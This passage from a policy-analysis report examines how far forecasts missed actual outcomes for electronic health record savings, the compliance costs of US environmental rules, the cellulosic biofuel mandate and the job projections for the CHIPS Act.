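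The three explanations are plausible, but Kellermann and Jones drew a stronger conclusion from them. They wrote that the fault lay in the design and use of the technology, not in their colleagues' analysis, and that the benefits should follow once the conditions assumed in 2005 are met. This makes the projection almost impossible to refute, because a defender can respond to any lack of savings by saying that providers are not yet using the systems effectively. The 2005 team had reasoned the same way when it treated studies that found no savings as cases of bad implementation. The reassessment also undermines RAND's reply to the budget office that faulty systems would not spread, since hospitals had kept buying systems that were hard to use and could not connect.

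### Comparing hospitals with and without records

Hospital accounts offer a better test than national spending, because RAND projected that about three quarters of the efficiency savings would come from hospitals. In *The Trillion Dollar Conundrum*, Dranove, Forman and colleagues (2012) examined operating costs at thousands of American hospitals between 1996 and 2009, as they adopted electronic records at different times. On average, costs rose slightly after adoption. Costs fell after three years at hospitals with good access to complementary resources, such as skilled software workers, but were still higher after six years at hospitals with poorer access.

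The hospitals chose when to adopt, so other changes at the same time may have affected their costs. The data also end before the first HITECH payments, at a time when few systems could exchange records. But these limits do not make RAND's projection much more plausible. Early adopters are likely to be the hospitals that expect to gain most, and hospitals that adopt only because of a subsidy may well do worse. The evidence from 1996 to 2009 is also similar to the evidence RAND used, except that it includes the hospitals where records did not save money.

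Other evidence suggests that electronic records can increase the use of care. *Digital Records May Not Cut Health Costs, Study Cautions* (Lohr, 2012) reported research finding that computerised records might encourage doctors to order expensive tests more often. The *New York Times* also described growing concern that the software raised costs by making it easier to bill for more services. The National Academy of Medicine's *Information Technology Interoperability and Use for Better Care and Evidence* reports that detailed studies have found benefits from particular functions, such as prompts and guidelines, but that none had shown a net benefit across the industry. *Should Government Subsidize Electronic Health Records?*, Marlow's review for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, judges that the subsidies largely failed to make care more efficient.

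Nobody has measured the national saving, so the share of the projected 81 billion dollars that was achieved is unknown. Hospitals' average saving before 2009 appears to have been about zero or slightly negative.

In 2005, RAND's researchers explained that doctors and hospitals pay for electronic record systems while insurers and patients receive most of the benefit, and concluded that government should subsidise the purchase. But a subsidy changes the incentive to buy a record system, not the incentive to order another scan. RAND used the payment system to explain why adoption was slow, but assumed it would not reduce the savings after adoption.

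Electronic records looked most promising in organisations without this conflict. Kaiser Permanente combines an insurance plan with its own doctors and hospitals, so it keeps the savings when a patient needs less care. Hagen and Richmond reported that Kaiser's doctors replaced some unnecessary office visits with telephone and email consultations in the regions where it had installed electronic records.

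## US environmental rules: forecast and actual compliance costs

The projections for home insulation and electronic records overstated a benefit. For environmental rules, US regulators have more often overestimated than underestimated the compliance cost, which is what regulated parties spend to obey a rule. Some rules cost less than forecast only because they achieved less than planned, and the usual ways of counting forecast errors cannot prove that the forecasters are biased.

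Since 1981, presidential orders have required federal agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of major rules before issuing them. In practice, major rules are those that affect the economy by $100 million or more a year. Agencies rarely check their forecasts afterwards, because doing so takes staff and money and may embarrass them. Independent researchers have made most of the detailed comparisons of forecast and actual costs, and they could study only the rules that had data.

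### Forecasts for 25 rules

*On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) compared regulators' cost forecasts with later estimates of the actual costs for 25 rules. Ten rules came from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), eight from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), and the rest from California and three countries outside the US. The study counted a forecast as accurate if the later estimate fell within 25 percent of it or within the regulator's forecast range.

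| What the regulator forecast | Too high | About right | Too low | Could not judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution or other harm removed | 9 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Cost per unit removed | 12 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Total cost | 12 | 5 | 2 | 6 |

In their abstract, Harrington and colleagues write that forecasts of total cost were too high for 12 rules and too low for 6. The 6 appears to be a mistake, because it matches their count of underestimates of cost per unit, and their rule-by-rule list has only two underestimates of total cost. Those two were for small rules, a pesticide ban and a safety standard for platforms on high-rise buildings.

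For the 18 federal rules, regulators' forecasts of cost per unit were too high six times, too low six times and about right six times. Regulators overestimated total cost mainly because they overestimated how much cleanup would take place.

Some rules did cost less than forecast because firms found better methods. OSHA's technical consultant expected a 1974 limit on workers' exposure to vinyl chloride, the raw material of PVC plastic, to cost $1 billion. Firms spent about a quarter of that, partly because a new process for stripping the chemical out of the plastic came on the market within a year. In another case, regulators expected a limit on a toxic chemical in cattle to force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 animals, but farmers took simple precautions and had to destroy only three.

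Rulemaking procedures also push the forecasts up. Many laws require the regulator to show that a technology able to meet the standard already exists, so analysts estimate the cost of that technology. Firms will use it only if they can find nothing cheaper, which makes the forecast closer to a maximum than an average. Agencies often soften a rule shortly before issuing it and do not always update the estimate. Industry will complain about a forecast that is much too low, but nobody has a similar reason to complain about one that is much too high.

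Different incentives may explain why regulators tend to overestimate costs while forecasts for public works tend to underestimate them. An agency and its contractors both benefit if a project looks cheap enough to approve, while the firms that must obey a rule benefit if it looks expensive.

### When a cheap rule is a weak rule

OSHA's consultant predicted that three steel firms would spend $91 million to protect workers from coke oven fumes. The firms spent $5 million to $7 million, mainly because they did not fully comply. OSHA also expected companies to invest $150 million in equipment to cut the lead in factory air. By 1994 they had invested $20 million. They relied on hygiene and protective gear instead, and the air in their plants still contained more lead than the rule allowed.

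The regulator overestimated the total cost of twelve rules, and for six of them it also overestimated the reduction in pollution or exposure. Harrington and colleagues use a made-up industry to show how this can happen. It has 100 plants, and each must spend $200,000 to cut its emissions from 100 units a day to 25. The table uses their numbers, adds a case in which half the plants ignore the rule, and values each unit removed at $4,000.

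| | Forecast | Cheaper method found | Half the plants ignore the rule | Plants already emit only 50 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | $20m | $10m | $10m | $20m |
| Units removed | 7,500 | 7,500 | 3,750 | 2,500 |
| Cost per unit | $2,667 | $1,333 | $2,667 | $8,000 |
| Benefit | $30m | $30m | $15m | $10m |
| Benefit minus cost | $10m | $20m | $5m | −$10m |

Total cost is half the forecast both when firms find a cheaper method and when half of them ignore the rule, so an evaluator who looked only at spending would report the same success in each case. But the rule's net benefit doubles when firms find a cheaper method and halves when half of them ignore the rule. In the last column, the cost forecast is exactly right but the rule does more harm than good, because the regulator used the wrong baseline and ignored what the plants had already done.

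A mistaken baseline can also inflate estimates of both costs and benefits. OSHA's consultant estimated the cost of a 1972 asbestos standard at twice its actual level because it assumed that workers breathed in far more asbestos than they did. Because their exposure was lower than assumed, workers also had less to gain from the standard.

### Later collections

Morgenstern, one of the three researchers, later led a project at Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, that produced new evidence. *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation* (Morgenstern 2018) reports 34 comparisons of forecasts with actual results, 12 for costs and 22 for benefits. The cost forecasts were too high in ten cases and too low in two. The benefit forecasts were too high in ten, too low in six and about right in six. Morgenstern describes this as a slight tendency to overestimate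 both, and warns that the cases are too few and too varied for statistical inference.

The cost result is weaker than it looks. Nine of the ten overestimates come from two programmes: energy standards for five household appliances, and loans for sewage treatment in four states. The appliance study credited the standards with every improvement beyond the government's forecast, including any that technical progress would have brought anyway. Morgenstern concedes that the loan requests used to measure sewage treatment costs may not measure them accurately.

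In the ten comparisons that cover both cost and benefit, the forecasters never overestimated both for the same rule. They overestimated the cost and underestimated the benefit of all five appliance standards. For the sewage loans they overestimated the cost but got the benefit about right, and for sulphur dioxide trading they underestimated the cost and overestimated the benefit. The slight tendency to overestimate both therefore appears only when different rules are pooled, and it does not show that weak compliance or bad baselines inflated both forecasts together.

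*A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021), a more cautious review by two EPA economists and a colleague at Resources for the Future, examined 28 peer-reviewed studies of 13 EPA rules. The team could compare total cost with the forecast for only three rules, and then only for some years, firms or types of cost. The EPA had probably overestimated the cost of two, for pulp and paper mills and for car painting, and had been about right on the early years of sulphur dioxide trading. Its forecasts of cost per unit were probably too high for four rules and too low for two. Fraas and colleagues concluded that they could not say whether the EPA generally overestimates or underestimates costs.

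Firms complied with 10 of the 13 rules studied in a different way than the EPA had expected. The agency thought most car factories would install expensive equipment to capture paint fumes. Instead, carmakers changed the paint, often across the whole company, which spread the cost over many plants. The most common cause of error was a mistaken baseline, which affected eight rules. The next was a failure to allow properly for new technology, which affected six. New technology can also work less well than expected. In Arizona, repairs to cars that failed a stricter emissions test were less effective and less durable than the EPA had assumed, and they saved less fuel.

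### Why the average ratio misleads

*Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (Simpson 2011) reviewed ten earlier surveys and found more overestimates than underestimates in each, though the margin varied. The published version of the Harrington study covers 28 rules, with 15 overestimates and 3 underestimates. A survey by the White House budget office found 16 overestimates, 12 underestimates and 12 forecasts that were about right. The surveys are not independent, since nine of the budget office's cases came from Harrington and colleagues.

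The surveys also tend to average the ratio of forecast to actual cost, which is the inverse of the realisation rate. The average is usually well above 1. Simpson, an EPA economist, objected that this would happen even if regulators were unbiased.

Suppose a regulator forecasts that two rules will cost $100 million each, but one costs $50 million and the other $200 million. Each forecast is wrong by a factor of two, in opposite directions. The ratios of forecast to actual cost are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25, so the regulator appears to overestimate costs by 25 percent. But the ratios of actual to forecast cost also average 1.25, so it appears to underestimate them. In total, firms paid $250 million, compared with a forecast of $200 million.

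The average ratio of forecast to actual cost is misleading because an overestimate can produce a ratio of 2, 5 or 50, while an underestimate always produces one between 0 and 1. The geometric mean treats the two errors equally. For ratios of 2 and 0.5, it is the square root of 2 × 0.5, which is 1 whether forecast cost is divided by actual cost or the reverse. Simpson gives the example of a rule that is equally likely to cost 50 or 150. A forecast of 100 is unbiased, but the ratio of forecast to actual cost will be 2 or 0.67, for an average of 1.33.

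Counting the overestimates also doesn't show how accurate the forecasts were in total. If a regulator forecasts a cost of $100 million for each of ten rules, and nine cost $70 million while one costs $370 million, then nine of the ten forecasts were too high but the total was exactly right. Simpson argues that this pattern is likely because total cost is the product of several uncertain quantities, such as the cost per plant and the number of plants, and such products tend to produce many moderate values and a few very large ones. In the Netherlands, regulators overestimated the cost of five out of eight environmental measures, but their combined forecast for all eight was only 13 percent too high.

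Simpson used a regression to test whether actual costs rise one for one with forecast costs. Across 18 rules, each extra dollar of forecast cost was associated with an additional 95 cents of actual cost. The standard error was 8 cents, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 77 cents to $1.13, and he could not reject the hypothesis that the forecasts were unbiased.

This result falls well short of showing that the forecasts are unbiased. The interval is consistent with forecasts running anywhere from about 10 percent too low to about 30 percent too high. Eight of the 18 rules are Dutch and only one is from the EPA, because most studies gave no usable figures for total cost. The data do support Simpson's other conclusion, that individual forecasts are inaccurate. The ratio of forecast to actual cost ranged from 0.2 to 11.2, so a regulator who corrected every forecast by the average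 error would still be far off on many rules.

### Sulphur dioxide trading

The best-known example of an overestimated cost is the sulphur dioxide programme in the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act. The law limited power plants' total emissions of sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain, and gave each plant allowances that each permitted one ton of emissions. A plant that emitted less than its allowances permitted could sell the spare ones or bank them for later. The price of an allowance should therefore be close to the cost of removing the last ton needed to meet the limit. Phase I began in 1995, and Phase II, which covered many more plants and set a tighter limit, began in 2000.

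Early industry forecasts put the cost of cutting sulfur dioxide emissions as high as $1,500 a ton. Allowances sold for about $75 in 1997 and about $150 by the beginning of 1999. Campaigners and officials cited the difference as evidence that government overestimates the cost of regulation, although the $1,500 was not a government forecast. The economist Dallas Burtraw, whose work Harrington and colleagues cite, thought the proper comparison was between a forecast of $250 and a price of about $125. This gives a realisation rate (the ratio of actual to forecast cost) of 0.5 instead of 0.1 or less.

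The table compares the 1990 forecast closest to the law's passage, by the consultancy ICF, with later estimates that Harrington and colleagues collected.

| | Forecast in 1990 | Later estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I, cost per year | $450m–$860m | $726m–$832m |
| Phase I, cost of the last ton | $199–$226 | $180 |
| Phase II, cost per year | $1.6bn–$5.3bn | $1.0bn–$1.8bn |
| Phase II, cost of the last ton | $564–$740 | $276–$498 |

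The forecast of total cost for Phase I was about right. The later figures for Phase II are lower than the original forecasts, but they are revised forecasts, because economists produced them before Phase II began. The allowance price in Phase I was low partly because companies had built expensive scrubbers, which remove sulphur from a plant's exhaust, and had cut emissions by more than the law required, leaving them with many spare allowances. The low price therefore did not mean that the programme had cost little.

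Much of the fall in the cost per ton came from cheaper low-sulphur coal. Railway deregulation, which was unrelated to the sulphur law, made it much cheaper to bring this coal from the western states to power plants further east. Burtraw estimated that this and other outside factors would have removed about two million tons of sulphur dioxide that forecasters had expected the law to remove. Companies no longer had to make the most expensive cuts, so the price of an allowance fell even without new inventions. The law also deserves less credit for the cleaner air, since those two million tons would have been cut without it.

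Better technology also contributed. Forecasters assumed that scrubbers would remove 80 to 85 percent of the sulphur dioxide and work 85 percent of the time, but both figures were about 95 percent. A plant that kept running while its scrubber was broken would have removed about 90 percent of its emissions over a year, instead of about 70 percent. Engineers also found that older boilers could burn a mixture with 40 percent low-sulphur coal, not the 5 percent forecasters had assumed.

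None of these studies measures how much of the gap between forecast and actual costs came from the policy rather than from cheap low-sulfur coal, and it may not be possible to separate the two cleanly. Railway deregulation made the coal cheap, and plants could switch to it because the law let each company choose how to cut emissions. A rule requiring every plant to install a scrubber would have lost that saving. The chance to sell spare allowances also gave engineers a reason to experiment with mixtures of coal. Trading between companies contributed less to the savings than economists had expected. Fraas and colleagues report that companies mostly moved allowances between their own plants or banked them, so the cost of cutting the last ton of emissions still differed from plant to plant. Some railways also charged more to carry the coal to plants that had no other supplier.

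Morgenstern describes a less favourable study of Phase II, covering the year 2002. It found that almost a quarter of the generating units were not using the cheapest way to comply, apparently because of state politics and regulation. Morgenstern therefore lists the cost as underestimated, while Harrington and colleagues list it as overestimated. They differ because Harrington and colleagues compared the 1990 forecast with later estimates, whereas the study of 2002 compared what companies did with the cheapest possible way to meet the limit.

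The 2002 study also found that trading moved emissions from plants west of the Mississippi to more densely populated areas in the east. As a result, damage to health that year was several billion dollars higher than if each plant had kept to its own allowances. This is evidence against unrestricted trading, but not against the limit on emissions, which is the same in both cases.

### Do agencies inflate the benefits?

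By contrast, Sam Batkins of the American Action Forum, a conservative research group, argues in an article for the libertarian Cato Institute that agencies have strong incentives to "sell" their rules and tend to exaggerate the benefits and understate the costs.

His best evidence on benefits concerns workplace safety. A study of six OSHA rules from the 1980s and 1990s found that the agency had overestimated how many deaths each would prevent. OSHA expected its rule on electrical work to save 97 lives a year, a 41 percent cut from a baseline of 235 deaths. The researchers put the baseline at 135, so a 41 percent cut would have saved only about 55 lives a year. OSHA also predicted that a scaffolding rule would prevent about 42 deaths a year, but annual deaths fell by only four between 1996 and 2002.

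Morgenstern's collection gives some support to this view of benefits. A food safety rule for egg farms had no detectable effect on the illness it was meant to prevent. Fraas and Egorenkov (2018), in *Retrospective Analyses Are Hard*, studied five of the costliest rules on toxic air pollution and found important reductions in printing and in pulp and paper. According to Morgenstern, they found little or no reduction in the other three industries.

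Batkins cites Morgenstern's project for its finding that ten benefit forecasts were too high, but he doesn't mention that it also found ten of the twelve cost forecasts too high. Harrington and colleagues considered whether the EPA and OSHA understated costs to win support for their rules, and rejected the idea because neither agency systematically underestimated costs. Batkins also relies on the Michigan insulation experiment, which tested a spending programme, not a regulation.

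His claim about benefits could still be right even though his claim about costs is wrong. An agency may exaggerate a rule's benefits to win support and overstate its costs to protect itself in court. Firms can more easily correct the cost estimate because they know what their own equipment costs, but they may know no better than the agency how many lives the rule will save. The same pattern can also arise when an agency isn't trying to win support. Morgenstern found that agencies relied on outdated information about what firms were already doing. In at least one case, the EPA ignored cuts that firms had made early in response to state requirements or voluntary federal programmes. If an agency counts those cuts as effects of its new rule, it will overestimate both the cost and the benefit.

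## The US cellulosic biofuel mandate: a quantity set before the technology existed

Many environmental rules can require only proven technology, but in 2007 Congress mandated the use of motor fuel made from the woody and fibrous parts of plants, which nobody was then making commercially. The required volume rose from 100 million gallons in 2010 to 16 billion in 2022. Output in 2022 was 669 million gallons, about 4 percent of the volume in the law, and nearly all of it was gas from rotting waste, not the ethanol that most of the debate had been about.

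### The path to 16 billion gallons

The mandate is part of the Renewable Fuel Standard, which Congress created in 2005 and expanded in 2007. The 2005 law required 250 million gallons of cellulosic ethanol a year, starting in 2013. The 2007 law required that volume in 2011 and 1 billion gallons in 2013. To qualify, a cellulosic fuel had to cause at least 60 percent less greenhouse gas emissions than the gasoline or diesel it replaced, so any shortfall in gallons would also reduce the emission cuts.

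American ethanol normally comes from corn starch. Cellulose, which helps make plant cell walls rigid, is harder to turn into fuel. A producer has to weaken the cell walls, split the cellulose into sugars with acid or enzymes, and then ferment the sugars. Cellulose is attractive because it can come from corn stalks, wood chips and grasses, which have little or no value as food.

Few analyses explain how Congress chose the yearly volumes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS)* (2015). Supporters argued that raw material would be plentiful and that the conversion technology was close to commercially proven. Some also assumed the government would provide substantial financial support. Other people already doubted the timetable.

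POET-DSM spent about $250 million on one of the first cellulosic plants, in Iowa, which could make 25 million gallons a year. That is $10 per gallon of yearly capacity, compared with about $2 for a corn ethanol plant built in 2006. At POET-DSM's size and price, meeting the mandate's 2022 target of 16 billion gallons would have taken 640 plants and $160 billion. The increase from 13.5 billion gallons in 2021 to 16 billion in 2022 would have required 100 new plants in a year.

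Costs would probably have fallen as companies gained experience, but the early plants were expensive, and many lenders thought them too risky to finance. Farmers also had reason to avoid long contracts for crops such as switchgrass, which takes about three years to mature. A recession soon cut demand for energy.

### Required, projected and produced

Congress allowed for a shortfall in production. By 30 November each year, the EPA had to project the next year's production. If the projection was below the volume in the law, the agency had to lower the requirement to the projected amount. The amount refiners and importers had to buy therefore depended on the EPA's forecast, while the volumes in the law worked as targets.

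The table takes its volumes and dates from the Congressional Research Service's *The Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS)* (2025). Its production figures for 2013 onwards come from the Alternative Fuels Data Center's *RFS2 Mandates and Net RINs Generated for Cellulosic Biofuels*. Production is measured by the tradable credits that producers generated, one for each gallon of ethanol or the equivalent energy in another fuel. All volumes are in millions of gallons.

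| Year | Volume in the law | EPA's projection | When the EPA set it | Produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 100 | 6.5 | February 2010 | 0 |
| 2011 | 250 | 6.0 (later withdrawn) | November 2010 | 0 |
| 2012 | 500 | 10.5 (struck down in court) | December 2011 | 0.02 |
| 2013 | 1,000 | 0.8 | August 2013, revised May 2014 | 0.8 |
| 2014 | 1,750 | 33 | November 2015 | 33 |
| 2015 | 3,000 | 123 | November 2015 | 140 |
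| 2016 | 4,250 | 230 | November 2015 | 191 |
| 2017 | 5,500 | 311 | November 2016 | 252 |
| 2018 | 7,000 | 288 | November 2017 | 315 |
| 2019 | 8,500 | 418 | November 2018 | 413 |
| 2020 | 10,500 | 510 | July 2022 | 506 |
| 2021 | 13,500 | 560 | July 2022 | 568 |
| 2022 | 16,000 | 630 | July 2022 | 669 |
| 2023 | none | 840 | July 2023 | 774 |
| 2024 | none | 1,090 (later cut to 1,010) | July 2023 | 1,013 |

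From 2010 to 2022 the law called for about 72 billion gallons in total, and producers made about 3 billion. The EPA issued its final figures for 2013, 2014, 2020 and 2021 after each year had ended (see the dates in the fourth column), so their close match with production is not evidence that it could forecast well.

### How biogas changed the count

Recorded production rose fortyfold between 2013 and 2014 because in July 2014 the EPA began counting compressed and liquefied natural gas made from biogas, the gas from decaying organic waste, as cellulosic fuel. Of the 33.4 million credits that the Congressional Research Service lists for 2014, 32.6 million were for biogas. Production of all other cellulosic fuels was 0.83 million gallons, compared with 0.82 million in 2013.

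Biogas has dominated ever since. Voegele (2018) reported in *Biodiesel Magazine* that ethanol accounted for about 10 million of the 227 million cellulosic credits recorded for 2017. The agency's *Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS) Program* (2025) states that gas meets over 95 percent of the requirement. If that share held in 2022, producers made at most about 33 million gallons of liquid cellulosic fuel that year, or 0.2 percent of the 16 billion the law required.

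The change was consistent with the law, which covers fuel from any cellulose that meets the emissions test, and biogas does replace fossil fuel in vehicles. But the growth in biogas is poor evidence that the mandate produced the technology Congress was counting on, because making biogas does not require turning wood or straw into ethanol at a competitive cost. A 2015 Senate bill that would have excluded biogas from the cellulosic category did not become law.

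### Why forecasts one year ahead also failed

The law set volumes up to fifteen years ahead, but the EPA's projections were also wrong when it had to look only one year ahead and could inspect a short list of plants. It projected 5.0 million gallons for 2010 and 6.6 million for 2011, measured in actual gallons, but producers made none in either year.

The EPA looked at each company's production plans and progress, and relied on the owners' expected start-up dates. The Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics agency, considered the same plants but assumed that a new commercial plant would run at 25 percent of capacity in its first year. It projected 3.9 million gallons for 2011, which was lower than the EPA's projection but still far too high, because it also relied on what the producers had said.

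The opening dates that plant owners announce are a poor basis for a forecast because most of the errors are in the same direction. A new plant can open years late or never but is unlikely to open years early, so adding up every announced plan gives a total close to the maximum possible output. Owners who are still raising money also have a reason to sound confident. When the total depends on a handful of plants, one failure can make the forecast badly wrong.

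Later announcements also proved too optimistic. In 2012 an industry group counted eight commercial plants under construction or preparing to start. Three opened in 2014, with a combined capacity of about 52 million gallons a year. The cellulosic ethanol recorded for 2017 from all producers came to 10 million gallons, less than a fifth of that capacity. By 2026 no producer in the United States had sustained commercial production of any cellulosic biofuel except biogas and a little ethanol from corn kernel fibre, according to the EPA's *Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS) Program* (2026).

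### The court's accuracy standard

The American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, sued over the EPA's projection for 2012. The EPA had chosen 8.65 million gallons, compared with the Energy Information Administration's 6.9 million. The EPA said it wanted to balance the uncertainty against "the objective of promoting growth in the industry" and feared that a low figure would depress the market.

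In January 2013 a federal appeals court struck down the projection. In *American Petroleum Institute v. Environmental Protection Agency*, Judge Williams (2013) wrote that the agency's method was unreasonable because it "did not take neutral aim at accuracy". He read the "projected volume" that Congress had asked for as a prediction of what would happen, and concluded that the programme's general purpose of promoting renewable fuel did not entitle the agency to bias the forecast.

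A footnote defines the standard mathematically. A method is biased if its overestimates, weighted by their probability, are deliberately larger than its underestimates. Suppose a plant is equally likely to produce nothing or 10 million gallons. A projection of 5 million is certain to be wrong but is neutral, because it is equally likely to be 5 million too high or 5 million too low. A projection of 8 million has an expected overestimate of 4 million (half of 8) and an expected underestimate of 1 million (half of 2). The neutral forecast is therefore the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Simpson applied the same test of bias to regulatory costs.

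The court did not object to the EPA's use of producers' statements, as long as the agency treated them with suitable caution, and it did not require the EPA to copy the Energy Information Administration's (EIA's) figure. The ruling could fix only part of the error. In 2011, using the EIA's lower estimate would have removed only 2.7 million gallons of the 6.6 million gallon error. The rest came from plants that both agencies expected to run but did not.

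Williams also distinguished the mandate from rules that force an industry to improve its own technology. Courts had upheld such rules for diesel engines, whose manufacturers had the expertise to meet them. The cellulosic mandate instead penalized refiners, who were the producers' customers and could do little to help them succeed.

Refiners could comply by buying waiver credits from the EPA instead of cellulosic biofuel. For 2011 they bought about 4.2 million credits at $1.13 each, paying about $4.8 million for not using a fuel that nobody made. That is a small sum for the oil industry, but it was a cost of using a forecast to encourage production.

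### Whether later projections improved

After the ruling, the EPA set the 2012 requirement to zero and withdrew the 2011 requirement. It also granted petitions to reconsider the 2013 figure.

The six requirements the EPA has since set before the start of the year are a fairer test. It overestimated production by 21 percent for 2016 and 23 percent for 2017, underestimated it by 9 percent for 2018, and was within about 1 percent for 2019. Its 2024 requirement was 8 percent too high. For 2025 it set 1.38 billion gallons, 14 percent more than the 1.21 billion it later cut the requirement to. Four of the six were clearly too high, but the errors were much smaller than in 2010 to 2012.

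Better methods explain part of the improvement. For new plants, the EPA began to estimate a range of production and pick a point within it, an approach the same appeals court upheld in 2017. Since 2018 it has projected biogas by applying the industry's recent growth rate to current production. But the fuel also changed, and forecasting the growth of a working biogas industry is much easier than forecasting when an untried process will start to work. The later record therefore doesn't show that the agency has become good at the original task.

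The EPA has also underestimated production. In December 2024, it proposed cutting that year's requirement to 880 million gallons, as Voegele reported in *EPA revises 2024 cellulosic RVO to 1.1 billion RINs* (2025), but production was 1,013 million gallons. One possible reason is that producers tend to generate many of their credits at the end of the year.

### Can an unreachable target still draw investment?

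Defenders of ambitious mandates argue that a cautious mandate keeps production low, because investors won't finance a plant without buyers and a large mandate assures them of buyers. The EPA made this argument in 2012. In 2015 one cellulosic producer said it would stop all future investment in the United States unless the agency strengthened its proposed requirements.

There is some evidence for this view. Companies built three commercial plants by 2014, and biogas output grew about thirtyfold over the next decade. But other policies also subsidised this production. Eight companies expected to open commercial cellulosic plants by 2017 had received $928.4 million in federal grants and loan guarantees since 2007, and cellulosic fuel also earned tax incentives. California has its own programme that rewards low-carbon fuel, and renewable gas supplies about 97 percent of the natural gas used by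 vehicles there. There is no comparison group, so nobody can say how much of the investment would have happened without the mandate.

The mandate also gave investors less assurance than its size suggests. They knew the EPA had to lower the requirement whenever it expected too little fuel, and the agency often announced the requirement late. The waiver credits, whose price fell from $1.56 in 2010 to $0.42 in 2013, also limited how much extra a refiner would pay for the real fuel. POET-DSM's plant cost $8 more per gallon of yearly capacity than a corn ethanol plant. To recover that difference with a 10 percent return over twenty years, an investor would need about 94 cents on every gallon, even with the plant running at full capacity. The law's 16-billion-gallon target did not fill this gap, though tax incentives and the fuel's value under the programme's other requirements could fill some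 of it.

A defender of the mandate can argue that the mistake was the waivers, not the target. If the EPA had held refiners to the volumes in the law, the first company to make the fuel cheaply could have charged them a very high price. Congress never tried this, so the evidence cannot rule out that it would have worked, just as the disappointing results from electronic records could not refute RAND's claim about what well-used systems would save. But refiners and probably drivers would have paid for it, with no assurance that more money would solve the engineering problems.

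Even if the defence is right, it justifies setting an ambitious target but not presenting it as a forecast, because refiners, investors and anyone counting the emission cuts need to know how much fuel there will be.

### The mandate in 2025 and 2026

The law lists no volumes after 2022, so the EPA now sets them itself and must choose a level it does not expect to waive. It has still had to waive part of the requirement for 2024 and 2025. When it set those volumes in 2023, it assumed that biogas production would be the limit. The limit was in fact the number of vehicles that can run on natural gas, because a credit counts towards the mandate only if the gas is used as transport fuel. Credits withdrawn because the gas went to other uses rose from 0.4 million in 2024 to 74.5 million in 2025.

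The EPA therefore changed its method for 2026 and 2027. It estimates how much natural gas vehicles will burn from their number, mileage and fuel economy, and assumes that 97 percent of it can be renewable, as in California. It then adds ethanol from corn kernel fibre, assuming that 90 percent of corn ethanol plants will make it and that it will be 1 percent of their output. Based on US ethanol production of 16 billion gallons in 2024, that would be about 140 million gallons. The 90 percent is an assumption about uptake, and is the part of the new forecast most likely to repeat the old error.

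The resulting requirements are 1.36 billion gallons for 2026 and 1.43 billion for 2027, according to a fact sheet from the EPA (2026). The 2026 figure is slightly below the original requirement for 2025 and is 8.5 percent of the volume that Congress set for 2022.

Both industries have gone back to court. The biogas producers' trade group sued on 1 June 2026 over the cut to the 2025 requirement, according to Ethanol Producer Magazine's *RNG Coalition files lawsuit challenging EPA's partial waiver of 2025 cellulosic RVO*, and a refiners' group had challenged the wider rule three days earlier. Industry observers cited in the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *EPA Finalizes Record-High 2026–2027 Renewable Fuel Standard Volume Obligations* warn that conservative targets may hold back the growth of biogas. The EPA made a similar argument about cellulosic fuel in 2012.

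## Chip factory subsidies: the US and European Chips Acts

To expand the manufacture of semiconductors, the chips in phones, cars and weapons, Congress subsidized factories through the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, which provided $52.7 billion. The European Union adopted its own Chips Act in September 2023. The best-known projections were for the number of jobs the American law would create and the EU's share of the world chip market. Economists have estimated that the American law added a little over a third of the projected jobs, but most of the factories it subsidizes have yet to open. The European Commission's own forecasts imply that the EU will miss its market-share target by a wide margin.

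### How the industry arrived at 42,000 jobs

In May 2021, before Congress had funded any subsidies, the consultancy Oxford Economics estimated their effect for the Semiconductor Industry Association, the chip industry's main American trade association. *Chipping In* (2021) projected that a $50 billion programme would add 42,000 permanent jobs to the industry, raising employment from 277,000 in 2020 to 319,000 in 2027.

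The programme was hypothetical, and the 42,000 came from an earlier report by the association and the Boston Consulting Group. That report estimated that companies would build 19 advanced factories in the United States over ten years if they received $50 billion, and nine if they received nothing. The 19 factories would employ 70,000 people, 42,000 of them in the ten extra factories.

The forecast therefore counted only the 42,000 jobs the subsidies would add, which is more careful than claiming all 70,000. But the earlier report had spread the construction over ten years, while Oxford Economics expected all 42,000 jobs by 2027. The forecast also implied that the extra factories would each have about a third more jobs than the others, 4,200 against 3,100.

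Oxford Economics assumed that each chip job supports 5.7 others, at suppliers and in the shops where workers spend their wages, which raised its projected total from 42,000 jobs to 280,000. It also projected an average of 185,000 temporary jobs a year from 2021 to 2026, while companies built and equipped the factories. The report adds up the yearly figures to get 1.1 million jobs, which counts a job lasting six years six times.

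The law Congress passed differed from the programme in the forecast. It set aside $39 billion for factories and $11 billion for research, which the forecast had left out. It also created a tax credit worth 25 percent of a qualifying investment, which companies could claim whether or not they won a grant.

### What additionality does to the headline

The forecast depends on how many of the 19 factories companies would have built anyway. The industry's estimate implies that subsidies cause 60 percent of the 70,000 jobs. Bartik's range for American state and city incentives was 2 to 25 percent. The table applies each share to the same $50 billion and 70,000 jobs.

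| Share of jobs the subsidy causes | Additional jobs | Cost per additional job |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no baseline) | 70,000 | $0.7 million |
| 60% (the industry's assumption) | 42,000 | $1.2 million |
| 25% (top of Bartik's range) | 17,500 | $2.9 million |
| 2% (bottom of Bartik's range) | 1,400 | $36 million |

Bartik's range is probably too low for chip factories. A city's tax break usually influences which American site a company picks, and it is often small beside the company's other costs. Chip makers, however, are choosing between the United States and Asia, where construction can be cheaper and governments have subsidised the industry for decades. The American grants are also large. The US Government Accountability Office's *Semiconductors* (2025) reports that the median award covers 14.2 percent of a project's expected capital cost. With the tax credit added, a typical project could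 recover close to 40 percent of its cost if all its spending qualified.

A share above 25 percent is therefore plausible, but the 60 percent figure came from a trade association whose members would receive the subsidies. For every ten percentage points that figure is too high, the forecast overstates the number of jobs by 7,000.

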